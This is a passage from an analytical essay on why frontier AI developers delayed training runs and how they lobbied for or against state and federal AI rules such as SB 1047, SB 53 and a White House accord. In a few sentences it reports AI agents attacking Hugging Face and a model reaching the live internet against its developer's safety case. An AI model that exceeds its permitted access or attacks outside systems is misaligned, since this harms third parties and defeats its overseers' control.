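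American securities law may explain this order of events, because it restricts what a company can publicise while it is selling shares. But those restrictions had not stopped Amodei from calling for slower progress in September. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. If reputation were the main motive, Anthropic should become less willing to delay now that it has sold the shares, unless it wants the same reputation with customers and governments.

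**Pressure from staff.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when researchers join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, developers are likely to favour visible measures that job candidates can name, such as a 14-day wait. Yet staff complaints at OpenAI did not delay GPT-4o, and there is no public evidence that staff demanded any of the 2026 pauses. Records of resignations and rejected job offers could show whether staff pressure rose before each decision.

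OpenAI's September pause was partly a response to an engineering problem. The company's case that its training was safe assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which had proved false. Even a company that cared only about money might stop to fix such a fault. A shortage of chips is a possible alternative explanation for Anthropic's November delay. The company was paying extra to rent computing power at short notice, so delaying the training run would leave more chips for paying customers. This is speculation, and Anthropic gives a different reason, but its records of how the chips reserved for the run were used between November and January could settle the question.

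Sincere concern about AI's risks is one possible explanation for Anthropic's safety measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that recent events had convinced him that AI's abilities were advancing faster than work on its risks. Moving more than 100 technical staff fits this claim, because rivals would gladly hire those researchers. But his concern has limits, since he still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Concern would be the most convincing explanation for an expensive measure that the company had kept secret and that no customer, regulator or employee had asked for, but such a measure would seldom become public.

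These motives can reinforce each other. A safety chief who sincerely wants a delay will find it easier to get one when the lawyers are also nervous and the test system is broken.

These cases do not show that developers became more careful between 2024 and 2026. The accounts of hurried testing came mostly from anonymous staff with complaints, while the accounts of restraint came mostly from the companies, so the apparent change may reflect who was reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI also had more dangerous models in 2026 and had just suffered serious incidents, so they might have acted more cautiously even if their priorities had not changed.

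These cases also cannot show whether one company's restraint leads others to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, but each had its own incidents to deal with. Google kept up its frequent updates, according to Rojas.

As of 3 December, Anthropic had not given an exact start date for its delayed run. It has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment by January. An extension would be fairly good evidence of concern, because the share sale is over and a second delay would shrink its lead further. But if the European Commission opens the formal proceedings that Bloomberg reported in December, Anthropic will also have a new legal reason to wait. A January start would be harder to interpret, unless the company publishes its standard and lets an outsider confirm that the company met it.

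## Lobbying against rules and asking for them

A developer that dislikes a rule can also try to change it. Companies write to legislators, hire lobbyists, pay trade groups to object on their behalf, and fund candidates. They help write the standards that specify what a vague law requires. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking for stricter limits than those in bills they had earlier tried to narrow or defeat.

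### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier safety law was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law a year later with much lighter duties.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
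| Release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban; developer must follow its own framework |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the models it controls | No such duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty |
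| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But the percentage penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that skipped an audit without causing either would not have faced them.

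Anthropic clearly influenced SB 1047. In July 2024 it told Wiener it would support the bill if he amended it to drop a planned state agency for frontier models, limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and remove the checks on cloud customers. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should hold companies responsible for bad outcomes instead of prescribing methods. In August Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed enforcement before harm, and he publicly credited Anthropic with several of the changes. The checks on cloud customers stayed. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

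OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate these dangers and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Google opposed it too. Meta objected that the bill would discourage open release by making developers responsible for what other people did with published models. Elon Musk supported it.

Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, writing that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 follows that advice closely. The release ban, the shutdown duty and the checks on cloud customers therefore disappeared mainly because of the veto. Company letters may have influenced Newsom, but nobody can tell how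 much.

Later cuts to SB 53 are better evidence of lobbying against that bill. A draft from summer 2025 required independent audits starting in 2030, and Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions. The article doesn't establish which company got the audits removed.

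In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law, SB 53, includes a much narrower version, which applies only to incident reports and lets the state accept those made under equivalent federal rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September but suggested it require more detail about tests.

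### New York, Illinois and Brussels

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it as too broad and warned that its large fines could threaten smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it didn't apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced most of the text with California's wording and removed the ban. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. They had already published frameworks, and complying is cheaper when both states impose the same duties.

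In Illinois, developers disagreed most clearly over SB 3444, which did not become law. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, a developer that carelessly caused a disaster could have avoided paying the victims because it had published the right documents. The governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits, a requirement that California had dropped.

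OpenAI's public statements on regulation have differed from its private lobbying. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A month later TIME published a document that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The EU had been considering whether to put general-purpose models in its high-risk category, but the final AI Act gave them separate duties instead. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar result, so it can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

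A company can support one rule and oppose another without being a hypocrite. Altman's licensing proposal covered future models much more powerful than GPT-3. But the licence was only an idea, whereas officials in Brussels had a draft, and a company risks little by asking for a rule that no legislature is about to pass.

### Override of state law

A federal law that overrides state law can raise the standard everywhere or remove it, depending on what replaces the state rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws if they shared information with the federal government voluntarily. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

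CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei publicly opposed the freeze and asked Congress for transparency rules instead. In June 2026 Anthropic said that state laws should stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). That proposal included civil penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations.

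The order in which Congress acts also matters. An override can take effect as soon as the president signs it, but a federal testing system needs staff, trained assessors and tests that don't yet exist. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on federal plans, calls this gap the real hazard. If the override applied in 2027 and the tests weren't ready until 2030, developers would have no state duties and no working federal ones for three years. A company that wanted no regulation could therefore support a strict federal law with an early override.

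ARI, an advocacy group, wants any federal override of state law to be narrow and says that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. When David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, proposed a federal plan in March 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called it a "Big Tech wish list".

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, though much of it concerned social media, privacy and other subjects.

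These are small sums for the companies involved. By the earlier estimate, releasing a new model one day sooner could be worth $7.4 million to Anthropic, more than twice what it spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. Federal disclosure forms name the bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side the company took, so it is hard to tell what the companies were lobbying for.

Election spending is much larger. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours one light national framework over separate state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave with his wife. Its first target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

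In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. That same month The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so they are not final totals.

Brockman's donations were personal, and OpenAI has said that it doesn't fund super PACs. But a candidate who had watched the group spend against Bores could reasonably expect the same treatment for sponsoring a strict state law. That expectation could influence legislators who never receive a letter from a company, and its effect would be very hard to detect in the text of a bill.

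### The turn towards binding rules

Company leaders had asked for regulation before 2026. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority to inspect the most advanced AI projects. They thought stopping the technology would be risky and difficult, and they wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high threshold from licences and audits. Microsoft called for licences for highly capable models the same year.

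The later proposals are more specific. In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 essay that accompanied Anthropic's proposal, AI moves far too fast for slow political institutions. He argued that binding rules should now go beyond transparency. In September, after the agents' attacks, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint work by democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Part 2, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describe:

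1. Companies assess the risks before they train a model and before they use it internally, and publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and a regulator can block a dangerous one.
3. Independent evaluators get the same kind of access as employees.
4. A new frontier model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to build a more advanced one.
5. A company meets mandatory safety thresholds before it advances its models further.

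The second principle goes further than SB 1047, which relied on developers' own judgement before release and required no official approval. In 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to limit what the state could do before harm occurred, but it now wants the government to be able to stop a release. Its models are far more dangerous than they were then, which is reason enough to change its mind, though a national rule would also cost it less than different rules in each state.

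Altman and Brockman published their own statement a few hours after Part 2. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that it proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. The limits could rise as safety improves. Altman and Brockman present their proposals as standards for AI developers to share, whereas Amodei's five principles are for Congress.

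OpenAI suggests measuring these levels partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is

1 / √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

which is as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower is better. The measure is cheap and changes smoothly, so a company can't easily cross a threshold without noticing. But companies divide text into fragments differently, and a model that saw the test text during training will score too well. A regulator would need a secret common text and a common unit before it could compare companies. Perplexity also measures general ability, and two equally able models can differ greatly in how willing they are to help an attacker. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether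 people can still monitor the model.

AI companies may need a law to coordinate a slowdown, even if they all want one. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman told staff the company might slow advanced development and seek coordination with other laboratories, and that such an agreement could face antitrust challenges. Competition law restricts private agreements between competitors to delay products because they can harm customers. A statute could permit the agreement or make it unnecessary.

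### The White House accord

President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms:

- controls on what models can do and on unintended hacking, during both training and use;
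- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems.

The signatories will also meet to set standards, and they accept in the accord that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Google's auditor could use harder tests than Meta's, so clean reports for both would not show that the companies were equally careful.

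Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code, but it gives up little under the accord, which lets companies choose their tests and has no penalties. Microsoft did not sign the accord, although *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic as a company raising alarms about safety.

Google's position is less clear. Sacks says that Demis Hassabis supports a supervisory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a government regulator. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Given the race models, these releases are not evidence of either insincerity on Hassabis's part or restraint.

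### Relief from rivals

One explanation for these requests comes from the race models. A common rule lets a company spend more time on safety without being overtaken.

A company with this motive would want a rule to cover every developer close enough to overtake it, and would not care about those far behind. It would want open models covered once they were as capable as its own, since a rival could otherwise escape the rule by publishing its weights. Audits would have to use the same tests for everyone and produce results that rivals could trust. Penalties would have to grow with revenue, because a flat fine would hardly affect the largest rivals. The company would not want a liability shield that let a careless competitor save money on safety.

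This motive also explains why Amodei combines a slowdown with measures against Chinese developers. American companies would gain little safety from slowing each other down if China could overtake them. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists three such measures: export controls on chips, better security at American laboratories, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. All three would also protect Anthropic's sales, so supporting them is consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one.

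### A burden on smaller rivals

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that endangered AI start-ups. He doesn't dismiss the dangers of AI, but thinks Amodei exaggerates them. In August 2026 he called the proposed supervisory body a "DMV for AI" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026), after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for tests while China moved ahead.

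His argument can hold even if compliance costs the established developer money. Suppose required tests cost $50 million a year, and a start-up is about to take $500 million of yearly sales from an established developer, which earns a 40% profit on them. If the tests keep the start-up out, the established developer keeps $200 million in profit and pays $50 million for the tests, so it comes out $150 million ahead. If the law instead exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up can take those sales before it has to pay for any tests, while the established developer still pays $50 million and gets no protection.

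A company seeking this advantage would want thresholds low enough to catch growing challengers. It would want strict rules even for weak open models, because free models compete with paid ones. It would support expensive audits based on its existing methods, and flat fines, which hurt small companies most. It would also want legal protection for companies that complete all the paperwork, which it could afford more easily than smaller companies could.

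A testing queue could hurt both large developers and start-ups. If an agency can test two models a month and developers submit three, the backlog grows by one each month. After six months, a newly submitted model would wait three months. A large developer with frequent launches would lose more revenue, but a start-up may run out of money. The rules for which models are tested first would determine which companies are hurt most, so a company's lobbying over those rules would be better evidence of its motives than its support for testing in general.

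Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, similarly objects that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out competitors. He also says that Amodei never explains how to control the officials who could switch AI off. A regulator that gets nearly all its expertise from five companies may adopt their methods even if each company's advice is sincere.

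### What the companies supported

| Provision | Relief from rivals predicts | Burden on smaller rivals predicts | What companies supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Cover developers near the frontier and spare the rest | Reach growing start-ups | Anthropic backed SB 53, with its heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Open models | Cover only the most capable | Cover weaker ones too | OpenAI's leaders proposed sparing weaker ones in 2023; Meta opposed SB 1047 partly over open release |
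| Audits | Common tests and trustworthy results | Costly tests that suit established companies | Anthropic wants government or licensed testers; the accord lets each company choose |
| Liability | Penalties that grow with revenue, and no shield | Flat fines, and protection for compliant companies | Anthropic wants revenue-based penalties and opposed Illinois's shield; OpenAI supported the shield |

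Anthropic's record on thresholds and liability is better explained by a wish for relief from competitive pressure than by Sacks's argument that it wants to hold back smaller competitors. The same is true of its proposed waiting period, if the law covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does. The leader would then have to wait when a follower might not, and a company trying to hold back smaller competitors would be unlikely to design a rule that mainly delays itself. In the earlier example of a model that doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait would use up half of a three-month lead.

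A computing threshold can cover more companies over time without any new law. If the price of computing halved every two years, training a model with 10^26 operations would go from costing roughly $100 million to $25 million in four years, and many more companies could reach the threshold. SB 53's revenue test would still exempt them from the heaviest duties, but a federal law without such a test would not. Pre-release approval would also be harder for developers of open models, even if the same rule applied to everyone, because they can't fix a model after publishing it.

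The evidence on audits doesn't clearly support either side. Common tests are essential for relieving pressure from rivals, but a start-up would also have to pass them, and the accord's signatories plan to develop standards among themselves. OpenAI's support for the liability shield fits Sacks's prediction, but companies of every size would like to pay less after an accident, and that simpler motive explains the support just as well. It also explains much of the lobbying against SB 1047 and for the ten-year freeze, since neither campaign tried to put costs on smaller rivals. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits and government purchasing preferences for safety, partly because they impose no compliance costs and so avoid this resistance.

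Publicity is another possible motive. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, connects the September appeals to the coming elections and planned share sales. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. Its 2025 opposition to the freeze and its endorsement of SB 53 support this claim, but OpenAI changed its position much more sharply after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

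The strongest supporters of restraint do not think Anthropic's proposals are strict enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, while Amodei rejects a full halt. On the other side, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his ideas outside Anthropic.

Congress could test the two explanations by changing the proposal to pay for small developers' tests and have independent scientists write them, without input from the largest companies on the pass mark. The revised rules would still ease competitive pressure, because every serious competitor would face the same limits, but they would no longer give large companies an advantage over smaller ones. Lobbyists for a company that wanted that advantage would be expected to object.
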